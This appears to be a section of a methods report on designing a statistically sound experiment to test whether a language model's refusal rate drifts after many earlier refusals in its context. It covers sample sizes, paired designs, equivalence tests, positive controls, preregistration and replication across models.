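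To estimate an average refusal rate, a new request usually adds more information than another answer to an old one. Repeated answers are still useful because models can refuse a request in one run and comply in another. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that one answer per request would misclassify 7.6% of requests. It recommends at least three answers per request for benchmarks and ten or more for decisions about releasing a model.

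Each request should also have its own set of histories. If every request followed the same 64,000 tokens, an oddity in that text could affect all the answers, and the experiment would in effect have tested one history. *GYROval* (2026) describes this general error, pseudoreplication, in which researchers treat repeated measurements of one thing as independent.

### Using the same requests in every condition

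Those figures assume that each condition uses different requests. A paired design uses the same requests in every condition and compares each request's results across conditions, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out. *Effort-based decision-making and cognitive fatigue* explains that psychologists can do something similar by bringing the same people back for a second session. People remember the first session, though, whereas a model with a fresh context retains nothing from earlier runs.

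Let r be the correlation between a request's true refusal rates in the two conditions. The number of requests is then roughly

1,090 × [ρ(1 − r) + (1 − ρ)/m].

With ten answers per request, ρ = 0.5 and r = 0.8, this comes to about 164 requests instead of 600. The saving depends on r, which a pilot study would have to estimate. Jordan found that the effect of an earlier refusal varied between requests, so r will be below 1.

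Including the break makes the experiment larger. To show that the break helps more after refusals than after filler, researchers have to compare two differences, which roughly doubles the variance and raises the number of requests to about 330. Testing several explanations also creates several chances of a false positive. If the experiment has four main comparisons and divides a 5% limit on false positives equally among them, it needs about 470 requests. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a slightly less strict correction that still keeps the overall chance of a false positive within 5%.

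With 500 requests and ten answers in each of the 56 conditions, the main experiment would produce 280,000 answers per model. The contexts would add up to about 12 billion tokens, or 1.2 billion if the software processes each context once and reuses the computation for all ten answers.

Finding suitable requests may be harder than running them. A request that the model always refuses can't show an improvement, and it may be too clear-cut to show a decline. Jordan began with 7,664 prompts and found only 9 to 144 per model that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. An experiment based on operators' rules has an advantage because researchers can write as many rules as they need. They should remeasure the starting refusal rate in the main experiment, since requests refused 80% of the time in a small pilot will often have a different true rate.

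### Showing that there is no effect

If a difference is not statistically significant, there may be no effect, or the experiment may have been too small to find one. An equivalence test can distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers first choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two tests, one in each direction, to reject differences larger than this margin. In practice, they calculate a 90% confidence interval and check that all of it lies within the margin.

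The 2021 replication shows why researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results. Its estimate of d = 0.06 has a 90% interval from about −0.01 to 0.13. This result counts as equivalent to no effect with a margin of 0.15 but not with a margin of 0.10, so a researcher who chose the margin afterwards could report either conclusion.

If the model's true refusal rate is 80% in both conditions, showing that the rates are equivalent within 5 points takes about 1,100 independent answers per condition, close to the number needed to detect a 5-point fall. A 2-point margin takes about 6,850. The paired design reduces these numbers to about 165 and 1,030 requests, with ten answers each and before any correction for multiple tests. The experiment therefore cannot show that earlier refusals have no effect at all, but it could feasibly show that 400 of them change the refusal rate by less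 than 5 points.

A null result also needs evidence that the experiment could have detected an effect. Kaur recommends a positive control, a model known to have the property being tested. Here, researchers could train a copy of an open model to refuse less after many refusals and recover after light conversation. If the experiment did not detect depletion in that copy, finding none in the original would mean little.

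### Preregistration and replication

Before collecting data, researchers would publish the rules, requests, histories, model versions, judge instructions and margins. Vohs and colleagues also recorded in advance which conclusions they would draw from different possible results, and registered opposing predictions about motivation from the strength model and its rival. The table of supporting results could serve the same purpose here. Pilot studies can remain flexible if researchers publish them too and exclude their data from the main analysis. The first analysts should not know which results belong to which condition.

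Every model should go through every condition, which would avoid the gap in Gamage's study, but a result from a few models would still be weak evidence about language models in general. If researchers want to generalise across models, each model counts as one cluster, however many answers it gives. *GYROval* notes that with 11 to 20 models, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% can have an actual rate of 8% to 12%, and that the usual minimum is about 50 clusters. A smaller panel can support separate conclusions about each model in it. Researchers should preregister how many of those models must show an effect before they call it common.

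Open models are better for the main experiment because other teams can run the same weights. Eight of the nine models in Jordan's study were commercial services that the provider could change without notice, so a later failure to replicate the results might be due to a change in the model.

At least two teams should take part, including one that expects to find functional depletion. That team should approve the refusals, the sorting task and the length of the break before anyone sees a result, much as specialists in ego depletion proposed the tasks for the 2021 replication. The second team should write its own rules, requests and histories, because reusing the first team's texts would check the computation but not whether the result holds for other texts.
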